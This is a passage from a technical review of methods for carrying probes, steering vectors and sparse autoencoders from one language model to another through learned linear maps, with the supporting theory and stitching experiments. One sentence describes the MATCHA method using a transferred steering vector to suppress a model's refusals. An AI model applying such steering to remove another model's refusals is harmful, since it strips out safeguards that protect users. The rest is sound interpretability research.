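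| Score in B with $Mw$ = (2, 0.5) | 12.25 | 4.75 |

The forward-mapped probe fails because B's states already have a doubled first coordinate, and multiplying the probe by $M$ also doubles the probe's weight on that coordinate. The correct probe halves the original weight instead, which cancels the doubling in B's states.

Using the probe rule on a steering vector causes the opposite error. Adding (1, 1) in A corresponds to adding (2, 0.5) in B. The probe rule instead gives (0.5, 2), which corresponds to adding (0.25, 4) in A, almost entirely along the second coordinate.

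When the probe and the steering vector are each mapped by their own rule, steering changes the probe's score by the same amount in both models. In A, adding (1, 1) raises the score by 2. In B, the probe is (0.5, 2), and adding (2, 0.5) raises its score by 1 + 1 = 2. In general, the change in B is $w^\top N M \delta$, so how closely it matches the change in A depends on how well the two maps undo each other. Maps fitted by separate regressions do this imperfectly, while Chen and colleagues train their maps to undo each other.

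Fitting a separate map for the reverse direction is safer than inverting $M$. If the models differ in width, $M$ has no inverse. Even at equal width, inverting it is risky, because regression shrinks the directions it predicts badly and the inverse would enlarge them.

The reverse map $N$ comes from ridge regression, which fits each output coordinate separately and has a solution that is linear in the outputs. The transferred probe $N^\top w$ is therefore the same vector that a researcher would get by regressing A's probe scores directly on B's hidden states, using the same anchors and penalty. Under that penalty, it is the best linear approximation to A's probe scores from B's states on the anchor texts.

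For a rotation $Q$, the reverse map is $Q^\top$, and the two rules coincide:

$$N^\top w = (Q^\top)^\top w = Qw.$$

Scaling the whole map by a single factor changes only the lengths of the transferred vectors. The rules give different directions only when the map stretches some directions more than others.

### What the wrong rule does in practice

Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. The six ordered pairs of models and two concepts give 12 comparisons for each kind of tool. The steering vectors are mean differences. Probes are measured by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it (0.5 is chance). In the table below, 1 means as good as the target's own tool, and 0 means no better than chance for a probe or no effect for a steering vector.

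| Tool and direction of transfer | Correct rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probe into Gemma (4 cases) | 0.86 to 0.91 | −0.10 to 0.17 |
| Probe into LLaMA or Qwen (8 cases) | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| Steering vector out of Gemma (4 cases) | 0.62 to 0.81 | −0.13 to 0.07 |
| Steering vector out of LLaMA or Qwen (8 cases) | 0.44 to 0.93 | 0.21 to 0.85 |

The correct rule was better in all 24 comparisons, but the margin can be small. A truthfulness steering vector mapped from LLaMA to Qwen kept 0.64 of the native effect under the steering rule and 0.61 under the probe rule, so a test of that case alone would suggest that the choice of rule hardly matters.

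The failures involve Gemma because its mean difference is unusual in that it steers the model but barely beats guessing as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred mean differences with the probe rule and used them as probes, the directions' accuracy in the target correlated with their accuracy in the source (0.98 over the 12 cases). With the steering rule, it correlated instead with the accuracy of the target's own mean difference (0.95). The probe rule thus preserves what a direction detects, while the steering rule preserves how it shifts the hidden state. Both correlations come mostly from the difference between Gemma and the other two models, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent cases would provide.

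Another control was a rotation fitted on the same neutral texts. In 10 of the 12 cases, probes transferred by the rotation did about as well as those transferred by the reverse ridge map (0.80 to 0.95, against 0.81 to 0.91). The exceptions were the two sentiment probes transferred into Gemma, which scored 0.57 and 0.76 with the rotation, against 0.86 and 0.91 with the reverse ridge map. For truthfulness, transfer into Gemma scored about 0.9 with the rotation and 0.10 with the forward ridge map. The neutral anchor texts therefore did not cause the failures in the table's first row. Sadeghi and Becker did not try steering with the rotation.

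### Transferring a whole sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder contains both kinds of tool. Its encoder scores the hidden state against every dictionary entry, and its decoder adds up the directions of the active entries:

$$f = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets low scores to zero. Each row of $W_e$ acts as a probe, and each column of $W_d$ acts as a steering vector. To use A's autoencoder on B's states, map the state into A, run the autoencoder, and map the result back:

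$$M\big[\,W_d\,\sigma\big(W_e(N h_B + c) + b_e\big) + b_d\,\big] + b.$$

Chen and colleagues observe that this is just another sparse autoencoder. Multiplying out the brackets gives its weights:

$$W_e' = W_e N, \quad b_e' = W_e c + b_e, \quad W_d' = M W_d, \quad b_d' = M b_d + b.$$

These multiplications apply the probe rule to the encoder rows and the steering rule to the decoder columns. The autoencoder then runs on B without either map. The offsets don't affect a ranking by probe score, but they matter here because $\sigma$ applies a threshold to each score, so a shifted score can switch an entry on or off.

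The derivation holds only if every step outside $\sigma$ is affine. OpenAI's published autoencoders for GPT-2 first normalise each state, which is not an affine operation, so Chen and colleagues trained their own for that model.

Even an autoencoder that reconstructs A's states perfectly would make errors after transfer to B. Its output would be $M(N h_B + c) + b$, which is B's state mapped to A and back, so its error would equal the round-trip error. Chen and colleagues give this as another reason to penalise round-trip error when training the maps.

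If A is the smaller model, part of that loss is unavoidable. $N$ maps B's state to only $d_A$ numbers, the length of A's state, so $W_e N$ depends on at most $d_A$ independent directions in B. The outputs of $M W_d$ also span at most $d_A$ dimensions. Both limits hold because the rank of a matrix product cannot exceed the rank of either factor. The 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models have states of 2,304 and 3,584 numbers, so a dictionary transferred from the smaller to the larger misses at least 1,280 dimensions, however many entries it has. Chen and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why transferred autoencoders reconstruct states less accurately. Further training on B's states can remove the limit, because the weights no longer have to be products of this form.

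### Moving the tool or moving the state

So far the tool moves once and then works in B's coordinates. The alternative is to leave the tool in A's coordinates and move the state at each use. Wang and colleagues do this in Command-V. Apart from notation, their formula is

$$h_B \leftarrow h_B + M\,\Delta(N h_B),$$

where $\Delta(h)$ is the change that the tool makes to a state $h$ in A. Only this change returns to B. If the whole edited state returned, B would lose everything that doesn't survive the round trip. Model A never has to run, so a small device could use a tool from an 8-billion-parameter model without downloading that model.

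For a fixed steering vector and affine maps, the two approaches give identical results: $\Delta(h)$ is always $\delta$, so B receives $M\delta$. The same goes for a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder. The tools in Command-V are small trained adapters, whose change does depend on the state:

$$\Delta(h) = U(Vh + a).$$

$V$ reduces the state to 8 numbers and $U$ expands them again. These adapters could also be converted once, to $VN$ and $MU$. From Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B, the two conversion matrices for one pair of layers together have 25.2 million entries, while $VN$ and $MU$ would have about 66,000. This would save little time, because each adapter runs only once per reply, after the model has read the prompt.

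Command-V's maps have no offset. This is harmless on the way back, where they carry only a change in the state, but it could distort the whole state that the adapter receives on the way in.

MATCHA, the layer-blending method of Sudakov and colleagues, must map states rather than steering vectors, because its nonlinear map has no single matrix to apply to a vector. To suppress refusals, they map B's states at the last prompt token into A's space at every layer, apply A's steering vector there, and map the resulting change back. They then recompute the token's states in B with the changes added. Using a probe only requires mapping the state into A's space and scoring it there. Each mapping takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so speed is not a problem. However, the method never produces a single vector for B that a researcher could compare with B's native direction.

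### Resetting the strength

A learned map can give a steering vector the right direction in the target model but the wrong length. A perfect affine map would get both right, but ridge regression shrinks the parts it predicts poorly. A rotation keeps the source's length, so a vector from LLaMA would be far too short for Gemma's much larger hidden states. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) transfers steering vectors with a rotation fitted on other concepts' vectors, and therefore sets the step size separately for each target model.

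Sadeghi and Becker discard the length by scaling the mapped vector to a unit vector $w$. They steer by adding $a \lVert h \rVert w$, so $a$ is the size of the push relative to the hidden state $h$. The same $a$ can still have very different effects in different models. A value of $a = 0.1$ works for LLaMA and Qwen, but in Gemma it has about 100 times the intended side effect, so they use 0.01 there.

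They measure the side effect on 200 neutral sentences, as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure, in nats, of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push. They then compare transferred and native vectors at the same side effect, so that a stronger push doesn't give either an advantage. They set the permitted side effect to what the target's own mean difference produces at the chosen $a$. This works for an experiment, but someone who transfers a vector because they have no labelled examples for the target can't compute this limit. A fixed value might work instead, since the permitted side effects were all between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats.

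Chen and colleagues also scale the mapped vector to length 1, but then set the state's component along it to a chosen value, $\bar{z}$:

$$h \leftarrow h + (\bar{z} - v^\top h)\,v.$$

For a vector that switches the reply to German, $\bar{z}$ is the average of $v^\top h$ over German tokens, recomputed in the target model. The size of the push adapts to each token. However, computing this average requires running German text through the target model, and a researcher who has done that needs only some English text as well to compute a native vector.

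## Theoretical reasons to expect a linear map

Least squares returns a matrix for any two sets of vectors, even unrelated ones, so being able to fit a map does not explain why a good one should exist. The strongest reason to expect a good linear map is a theorem about models with identical outputs, but it covers only the last hidden state. Most probes and steering vectors are used on middle layers, for which there are hypotheses supported by mixed evidence.

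### Models with identical outputs

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two models of equal width always give the same probabilities, an invertible matrix turns the final hidden states of one into those of the other. The proof starts from the way a language model computes probabilities. Let $h(x)$ be the state from which the model predicts the token after text $x$, taken after the last layer and the final normalisation. The model also has an output vector $u(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary, and

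$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(u(y)^\top h(x)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(u(y')^\top h(x)\big)}.$$

Dividing the probability of $y$ by that of a reference token $y_0$ cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm removes the exponentials:

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = \big(u(y) - u(y_0)\big)^\top h(x).$$

Each log ratio is therefore a linear function of the state. Now take two models, A and B, whose states have $d$ numbers. Pick $d$ tokens and make the differences $u(y) - u(y_0)$ the columns of a matrix, $U_A$ for one model and $U_B$ for the other. Equal probabilities mean equal log ratios, so for every text

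$$U_A^\top h_A(x) = U_B^\top h_B(x), \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad h_B(x) = (U_B^\top)^{-1} U_A^\top\, h_A(x).$$

The matrix on the right contains only output vectors, so it is the same for every text.

In the earlier example with two numbers per state, suppose model A's difference vectors are (2, 0) for "good" against "bad" and (0, 2) for "mauvais" against "bad", while model B's are (0, 2) and (−2, 0). Both models then give the same log ratios on all four texts, and the formula returns the same quarter turn found earlier from two shared texts, but without using any anchor inputs.

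The last step needs $U_A$ and $U_B$ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. It requires at least $d + 1$ tokens whose output vectors differ in $d$ independent directions. Language models easily meet this condition. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a couple of thousand numbers per state.

Two models that use all their dimensions can't have identical outputs unless their widths are equal, because the rank of each model's table of log ratios over all texts and tokens equals its width. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes an extension to different widths, in which the linear relation holds only on a subspace of the states. The theorem also doesn't apply across model families with different vocabularies, because their models don't assign probabilities to the same set of tokens.

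### Nearly identical outputs

No two separately trained models have exactly the same outputs, and similar outputs do not guarantee that a linear map relates the models' states. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models, the usual measure of how similar their outputs are, can be arbitrarily small even when no such map exists.

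Two models can have a small divergence between their output distributions even when their hidden states are not close to linearly related, because unlikely tokens contribute little to the divergence. Suppose both models give one token a probability of 0.999. Model A gives two other tokens 0.0009 and 0.0001, and model B swaps these two probabilities. The divergence is below 0.002 nats, yet the log ratio of those two tokens is 2.2 in A and −2.2 in B, and log ratios determine the states. Nielsen and colleagues lengthen the output vectors until both models are almost certain of every prediction, which drives the divergence towards zero but leaves the mismatched states unchanged.

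They also found a similar mechanism in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, some of which had similar accuracy but very different representations. Language models are probably less affected, because the next word of a text is rarely as certain as the label of an image. Still, nearly all of the vocabulary has a tiny probability in any context, so the same problem could occur.

Stricter measures do guarantee a nearly linear map. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance between models from the variation in their log probabilities, so that differences on unlikely tokens also count, and prove that models close by this distance have nearly linearly related states. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a similar result for models with nearly equal logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The error in the linear map depends on the output vectors. If they have only small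 components along some direction of the state, the error in that direction can be large even when the logits differ only slightly.

### Why the theorem stops at the last layer

The proof works because the output is linear in the final state, apart from a normalising sum that cancels. It doesn't extend to middle layers, because the layers between them and the output are nonlinear. Suppose model A's state after some middle layer is $(s, t)$, while model B's is $(s, t + s^2)$. If B's later layers subtract $s^2$ and otherwise match A's, the two models have identical outputs. Their middle-layer states contain the same information, but no affine map turns A's states into B's.

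Roeder and colleagues used SVCCA, a correlation measure, to compare the four public sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The final states were much more correlated between models than states from three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, although its assumptions don't hold for these models because they differ in width and in their predictions. Gorbett and Jana's finding that linear maps worked only in the last one or two layers also fits the theorem.

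For earlier layers, *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* gives an identifiability result for states that reach the output through a nonlinear function. But *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* treats explaining affine relations in these layers as an open problem, one that would require showing how the later computation constrains the states before it. Any theorem that guarantees a linear relation has to restrict what the later layers can compute, because otherwise the $s^2$ example is a counterexample. Training might well favour simple arrangements over curved ones like B's, but equal outputs alone can't establish that.

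### Shared features seen through different projections

Bello and colleagues offer a reason that could apply at any layer. Their Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis is that, when models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map relates their hidden states at suitably chosen layers. The hypothesis is based on the idea that the training data contain a large set of features, such as "this text is French", and that every model learns the same set.

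In this picture each feature has a direction in a shared space with $D$ dimensions, more than either model has. A text activates a few features, each with some strength, and $z(x)$ is the sum of their directions weighted by those strengths. Each model holds a linear projection of this sum plus a constant:

$$h_A(x) = P_A\, z(x) + b_A, \qquad h_B(x) = P_B\, z(x) + b_B.$$

To get from A to B, estimate the shared vector from A's state and project it into B. With $P_A^{+}$ for the pseudoinverse of $P_A$, the map is

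$$M = P_B P_A^{+}, \qquad b = b_B - M b_A.$$

The argument depends mainly on using the same $z(x)$ in both equations, which assumes that the two models activate the same features with the same strength on every text. Under this assumption, both states are linear functions of one vector, so a linear relation between them is unsurprising. But shared data do not imply that the assumption holds. Model A might activate its French feature equally on every French token while model B activates its own strongly on the first few and faintly afterwards, and then no fixed matrix could produce B's feature from A's. Bello and colleagues recognise that different layers may activate different features, which is why they pair layers at similar relative depth.

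Even with identical features and strengths, the map is usually inexact. Substituting A's state gives

$$M h_A(x) + b = P_B\, (P_A^{+} P_A)\, z(x) + b_B,$$

which equals B's state only if the product in brackets has no effect that B can detect. Because $D$ is larger than A's width, that product deletes whatever part of the shared space A does not hold. The map is exact if B ignores the deleted part as well, or if real texts never vary in it.

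If the source model is too narrow to hold every shared feature, the features it drops are missing from the mapped states. Suppose the shared space has three numbers: sentiment $s$, language $l$ and formality $f$. Model B keeps all three, but model A can hold only two. If A drops formality and keeps $(s, l)$, the map from A to B gives $(s, l, 0)$. Steering vectors for sentiment and language transfer perfectly, but every mapped state lacks formality.

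If A instead squeezes language and formality into one number and holds $(s, l + f)$, the pseudoinverse divides the sum equally and gives

$$\left(s,\ \tfrac{l+f}{2},\ \tfrac{l+f}{2}\right).$$

A vector that makes A's text more French now makes B's text both more French and more formal. A map fitted by regression would divide the sum between the two features according to how much each varied across the anchor texts, so the side effect would depend on which texts were chosen. Mapping from B to A causes no trouble in either version, because everything in A's state can be computed from B's.

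### The dictionary test

Bello and colleagues support the picture with steering experiments, which are the better evidence, and with a test on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder test used dictionaries that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained on Gemma 2 for *Gemma Scope*. Each dictionary has 16,384 directions, and each direction has 2,304 numbers for the 2-billion-parameter model and 3,584 for the 9-billion-parameter model. If both dictionaries list the same features, one matrix should turn the larger model's directions into the smaller model's.

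The best such matrix left an error of about 114, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors over all entries. Bello and colleagues consider this small because the matrix they predict has 38 million entries, and they report much larger errors for random matrices of the same shape. They call the result strong evidence for their framework.

It is no evidence at all, because 114 is what two unrelated dictionaries would give. Lieberum and colleagues keep every dictionary direction at length 1 throughout training, and they leave the directions unscaled when they convert the autoencoders for release. The smaller model's dictionary therefore has a total norm of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$, which is the error one would get by predicting zero for every entry. Least squares always improves on that somewhat, even when there is nothing to find. With 3,584 predictors and 16,384 rows, it fits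 a share of about $3{,}584/16{,}384$, or 22%, of the squared norm by chance. The expected error for unrelated dictionaries is

$$128 \sqrt{1 - \frac{3{,}584}{16{,}384}} \approx 113.$$

The error per entry is small only because the entries are small. It is about 0.019, and a typical entry is about 0.021.

Bello and colleagues do not state the scale of their random matrices, but it cannot have been the same as that of the real dictionaries. A least-squares error can never exceed the norm of the target, so a random matrix with rows of length 1 would have left an error of at most 128, and most likely about 113. An error much larger than 114 means that the random entries were larger. If they had come from a standard normal distribution, for instance, the error would have been about 5,400, entirely because of their size.

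The test doesn't count against the hypothesis either, because it would probably have failed even if the hypothesis were true. The regression pairs row 500 of one dictionary with row 500 of the other, but each autoencoder starts from random directions, so its entries come out in an arbitrary order. The test assumes that the two orders match, although Bello and colleagues allow them to differ in their theory. They also pair layer 20 of 26 in the smaller model with layer 20 of 42 in the larger, and these layers are at very different relative depths. A fair test would match entries that are active on the same tokens, fit the matrix on some of the matched pairs and measure its error on the rest.

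Token vectors avoid the matching problem, because models in a family usually share a vocabulary. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 20,000 tokens within each model, then correlated the results across models. The correlations were high within the GPT-2 family. Among the Llama 3 models with separate input and output vectors, only the output vectors agreed well. These are the ones the identifiability theorem constrains, but the theorem doesn't guarantee similar angles, since an invertible matrix can change angles.

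The exception was Gemma 2, the family in the dictionary test, which had low correlations. A linear map could still exist for Gemma 2, but it would have to stretch some directions more than others.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they get larger and train on more data, whether the data are text, images or something else. Taken literally, this would make the map between two models more constrained than a general linear map. If the models agree on the dot product of every pair of centred states, up to one overall scale, their centred states can differ only by that scale and a rotation or reflection.

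Huh and colleagues' main evidence was overlap between nearest neighbours, which is a much weaker condition than agreement on all dot products. They ran vision models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and language models on the captions. For each item, they listed the ten nearest neighbours in each model and measured the share that appeared on both lists. This share was higher for stronger language models. But two models can have the same neighbours even when the map between their hidden states is nonlinear, and a linear map that stretches the space can change which neighbours are nearest. Neighbour overlap is therefore weak evidence of whether a matrix will transfer a probe.

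The strongest criticism is that even the overlap is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with up to 15 million candidate neighbours. For one vision model and one language model, the shared fraction of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions, the nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. The paper concludes that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. This matters less for maps between language models, because agreement between models of the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew.

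A second criticism is that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores by chance, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They estimate the chance level by shuffling which items correspond, then correct the scores for it. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction largely removes the increase in similarity with model size under SVCCA and Procrustes distance, which measure how well a linear map or a rotation could fit, but the increase in neighbour overlap remains. These results give little support to the idea that larger models are easier to align linearly. A given pair of language models may still have a good map, and fitting one and testing it on held-out text is a more direct check.

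Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to both criticisms in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the trend's disappearance can be an artefact of correcting the best score over many layers, so global convergence remains an open question. They attribute the fall in overlap on larger collections at least partly to the fixed number of neighbours, since the ten nearest neighbours to an item are much closer to it in a collection of millions than in a collection of a thousand.

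### A rotation between output sensitivities

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, a paper from November 2026, compares the effects of hidden states on the output rather than the states themselves. At a chosen layer, Murphy and Brostow compute one vector per word, the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word at the current position or later. To do this, they average the derivative of the final state with respect to the layer's state over many texts. If $J$ is the resulting matrix, the vector for word $y$ is $J^\top u(y)$. These vectors connect the middle layers to the output, where the identifiability theorem applies.

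Across 207 pairs of language models from different families, the angles between these word vectors were similar. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 late in the network. Shuffling the words reduced it to about 0. Much of this agreement comes from the output vectors, which score 0.64 alone. The score was still 0.57 when the trained layers were replaced with random ones and the output vectors were kept.

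A rotation fitted on 6,000 words was then used to transfer the vectors of 300 others. Adding one word's transferred vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words in much the same pattern as adding the target model's own vector for that word, with a rank correlation of 0.78 at middle depth and 0.72 late in the network. Ridge regression reached 0.85 and 0.78. A rotation can therefore transfer most of what a linear map can here, and the remainder seems to come from stretching individual axes.

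The identifiability theorem permits any invertible matrix, so it does not explain why a rotation comes so close. Part of the answer may be that the normalisation in each layer lets a model's weights absorb a rotation of the states but not an uneven stretch, so the angles inside each model are not arbitrary. But this does not explain why two models would have the same angles. In a small vision model, replacing the normalisation with a different function also did not make rotations any worse relative to the best linear map. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the angles match for the Platonic reason, that models of the same world learn the same relations among concepts, but they have not tested this.

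## Experiments that run one model on another model's states

Theory does not settle whether a linear map works at middle layers, but stitching can test one directly. It feeds the source model's mapped states into the target model, whose remaining layers finish the computation. This is a stricter test than held-out error or retrieval, which do not run those layers.

### What a working stitch shows

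A working stitch shows only that the target's later layers can perform their task using the mapped states. The two models may still represent different information, as Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed by building such stitches in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*.

Smith and colleagues used a linear layer to join a network trained to classify plain squares by colour to the later layers of a network trained on grey handwritten digits. They assigned a digit to each of the ten colours and trained the linear layer to make each colour produce its digit. The combined network was right 100% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own images, although no coloured square contained a digit. Replacing the colour network with ten clusters of random vectors worked as well. The first part of the combined network only has to supply ten groups that a linear layer can tell apart,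 because training on the labels teaches the layer to map each group to its assigned digit.

*Model Alignment Search* (2025) adds that a successful map can ignore variation that occurs naturally in the target's states. The digit network's own states for a "7" presumably vary with slant and thickness, but a plain coloured square has neither. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to ordinary stitching, which doesn't account for what each model ignores. It proposes a version that accounts for this, which substantially reduced the joining layer's use of patterns that neither model had seen in training.

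In these examples the joining layer learns from labels. Researchers who map between language models usually fit the map to the target's own states, which is safer. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two methods on image classifiers. They used a very easy test, which was whether a layer resembles itself more than any other layer of the same network. Maps trained for correct answers passed for 64% of layers in a ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer, while maps fitted to the target's states always passed.

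Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is that training for correct answers produces states that the target would never produce itself but that happen to trigger the right output. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had already suspected this in *Model Stitching* because they could join a late layer of one small network to a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy.

The number of possible outputs also matters. A map could succeed on a four-option quiz by sorting texts into a few groups, much as in the digit example, but this wouldn't be enough for next-token prediction, where a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position. The best evidence therefore comes from maps fitted to the target's states and judged by next-token prediction on ordinary text. Even that evidence concerns only the state at the cut, since two models could reach equivalent states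 by different computations.

### Stitches within a family

Chen and colleagues report this kind of evidence for three pairs of models. They trained their affine maps on squared error alone and joined the models at middle layers (about three quarters of the way up for Gemma). They then measured next-token loss on web text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, so lower is better. Guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8.

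| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six stitches predict text far better than guessing, so middle-layer maps work within a family, but the drop in prediction quality varies. The stitch from GPT-2 small to medium gives the correct token about 27% less probability on average than GPT-2 medium does on its own, and the stitch from Gemma 2B to 9B gives it about 60% less than Gemma 9B does.

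No stitch beats the smaller model running alone, which supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the worse model of each pair limits the result. A natural explanation is that a stitch into a larger model gives its later layers only what the smaller model's early layers computed, while a stitch into a smaller model relies on that model's later layers to complete the computation. But only the stitch from GPT-2 small into medium comes close to the smaller model's performance. The other five do clearly worse than either of their models, so something else must also be lowering their performance.

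The round trips help show where the extra loss arises. When Chen and colleagues mapped Gemma 2B's states into the 9B model's space and back again, the 2B model's loss rose only from 2.52 to 2.53. The mapped states therefore contain nearly all the information that the 2B model's later layers use, but the 9B model's later layers use it poorly. This is possible because the training penalised round-trip errors, which trains the maps to preserve information even in directions that the 9B model does not use.

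Mapping the 9B model's own states down to the 2B model's space and back raised the 9B model's loss by 0.30, from 2.36 to 2.66. The resulting states lie in the same 2,304 dimensions as the states mapped up from the 2B model, so the 2B model's smaller width accounts for at most a third of the 0.92 increase in loss from the stitch.

### A stitch between two architectures

In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) stitched a transformer, a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, to a recurrent model, RWKV-4-Raven-7B. A recurrent model carries a fixed-size summary forward through the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Despite their different architectures, the two models are very convenient to pair because both have 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers, use the same tokenizer, and learned from the same base corpus.

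Kotama and colleagues' main map is nonlinear and uses the same weights for every layer. Each model has an encoder into a shared space and a decoder out of it. They trained each decoder to reconstruct its own model's states and the two encoders to agree, with no labels and no next-token loss. For comparison, they also fitted a separate affine map at each cut by ridge regression. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Guessing scores about 25%, Pythia alone 65.3% and RWKV alone 61.8%.

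| Source layers run | RWKV into Pythia, nonlinear | RWKV into Pythia, affine | Pythia into RWKV, nonlinear | Pythia into RWKV, affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.6 | 41.9 | 62.2 | 60.2 |
| 9 | 59.0 | 43.1 | 57.3 | 56.0 |
| 17 | 48.6 | 34.8 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| 25 | 47.0 | 39.4 | 59.6 | 59.2 |

An affine map from Pythia into RWKV does almost as well as the nonlinear one, even in the middle of the network. An affine map from RWKV into Pythia scores 8 to 18 points lower than its nonlinear counterpart. The affine and nonlinear maps differed in training objective and data, so Kotama and colleagues don't attribute the difference to nonlinearity itself.

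A stitch can also score well because the source model had nearly computed the answer before the cut. To check for this, Kotama and colleagues stopped Pythia after the same number of layers and sent its state to its own output layer, a procedure called early exit. Early exit scored 26.8% after 5 layers, about 41% after 17 and about 57% after 25. Running 25 Pythia layers and then 7 RWKV layers scored 59.6%, only about 3 points above early exit, so it is poor evidence that RWKV contributed anything. The stitch after 17 layers is much better evidence, because it scored 57.5%, about 17 points above early exit.

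The quality of the fit did not predict these results. From RWKV to Pythia, $R^2$ was between 0.555 and 0.575 at all four cuts, while accuracy fell from 59.6% to 47.0%.

The stitch also did much worse on text unlike its anchors, which came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and replies. With 5 Pythia layers followed by 27 RWKV layers, perplexity (the exponential of the next-token loss) was 3.85 on Alpaca, close to RWKV's own 3.42. On Wikipedia articles it was 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV alone. An affine map fitted on Wikipedia text lowered the stitch's perplexity there to 21.7, so the choice of anchors caused part of the increase.

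### One model's last state and another's vocabulary

Gorbett and Jana's text-generation tests use only the target's output head (the matrix of output vectors). The source runs all its layers, an affine map converts its last state, and the target's output head picks the next token. A linear map has the best chance of working on the last state, because the identifiability theorem covers that state.

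Their first test was 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Source | Target | Source alone | Target alone | Source with target's output head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 70% | 42% | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 70% | 28% |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 58% | 42% | 58% |
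| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | 42% | 58% | 36% |

Gorbett and Jana emphasise that mapping from a stronger model to a weaker one works much better than the reverse. Most of this asymmetry follows from the design. The source model does all the reasoning, so the combined system never beats the source alone, and a stronger source gives a higher score. It is fairer to compare each score with the source's own accuracy. Strong-to-weak mappings then lose 0 to 2 points, and weak-to-strong mappings lose 6 to 14. This still suggests a real asymmetry, though each score has a standard error of about 5 points.

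A 1-billion-parameter target does not lower the result here, because it contributes only a vocabulary. In Chen and colleagues' stitches, a weak target does lower the result, because its layers perform the second half of the computation.

For longer text, Gorbett and Jana generated replies to 100 Alpaca prompts and had two language models grade them from 1 to 10. They report testing 34 pairs, but their appendix lists 29. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the grade correlated at 0.898 with tokenizer match, the share of tokens that match at the same positions when both tokenizers split the same text. A plausible reason is that the source's last state encodes a prediction of the source's next token, while a target that splits the text at different places needs a prediction of a different token.

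But the correlation mainly reflects a gap between two clusters. Of the 18 listed pairs without a small model, 11 have grades between 3.9 and 4.7, and the other 7 have grades between 1.1 and 1.9. Among the 11 successful pairs, the correlation is only about 0.4. Six of the seven failures use the output head of a Gemma model or of Mistral-7B, so the effects of tokenizer and model family are hard to separate.

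No simple tokenizer rule explains the seventh failure. Qwen2.5-14B with Mistral-Nemo's output head has a grade of 1.86, while Mistral-Nemo with Qwen2.5-14B's output head has a grade of 4.13, even though the tokenizer match is 0.672 in both cases. Qwen2.5-7B with the output head of Apertus-8B, whose vocabulary is nearly identical to Mistral-Nemo's, has a grade of 3.94.

Even the best mapped pair, Qwen2.5-7B with the head of Qwen2.5-14B, has a modest grade of 4.68. That is not far above the 4.00 of Qwen2.5-0.5B running alone, and below the 6.65 of Qwen2.5-14B and the 7.05 of Llama-3-8B, each running alone.

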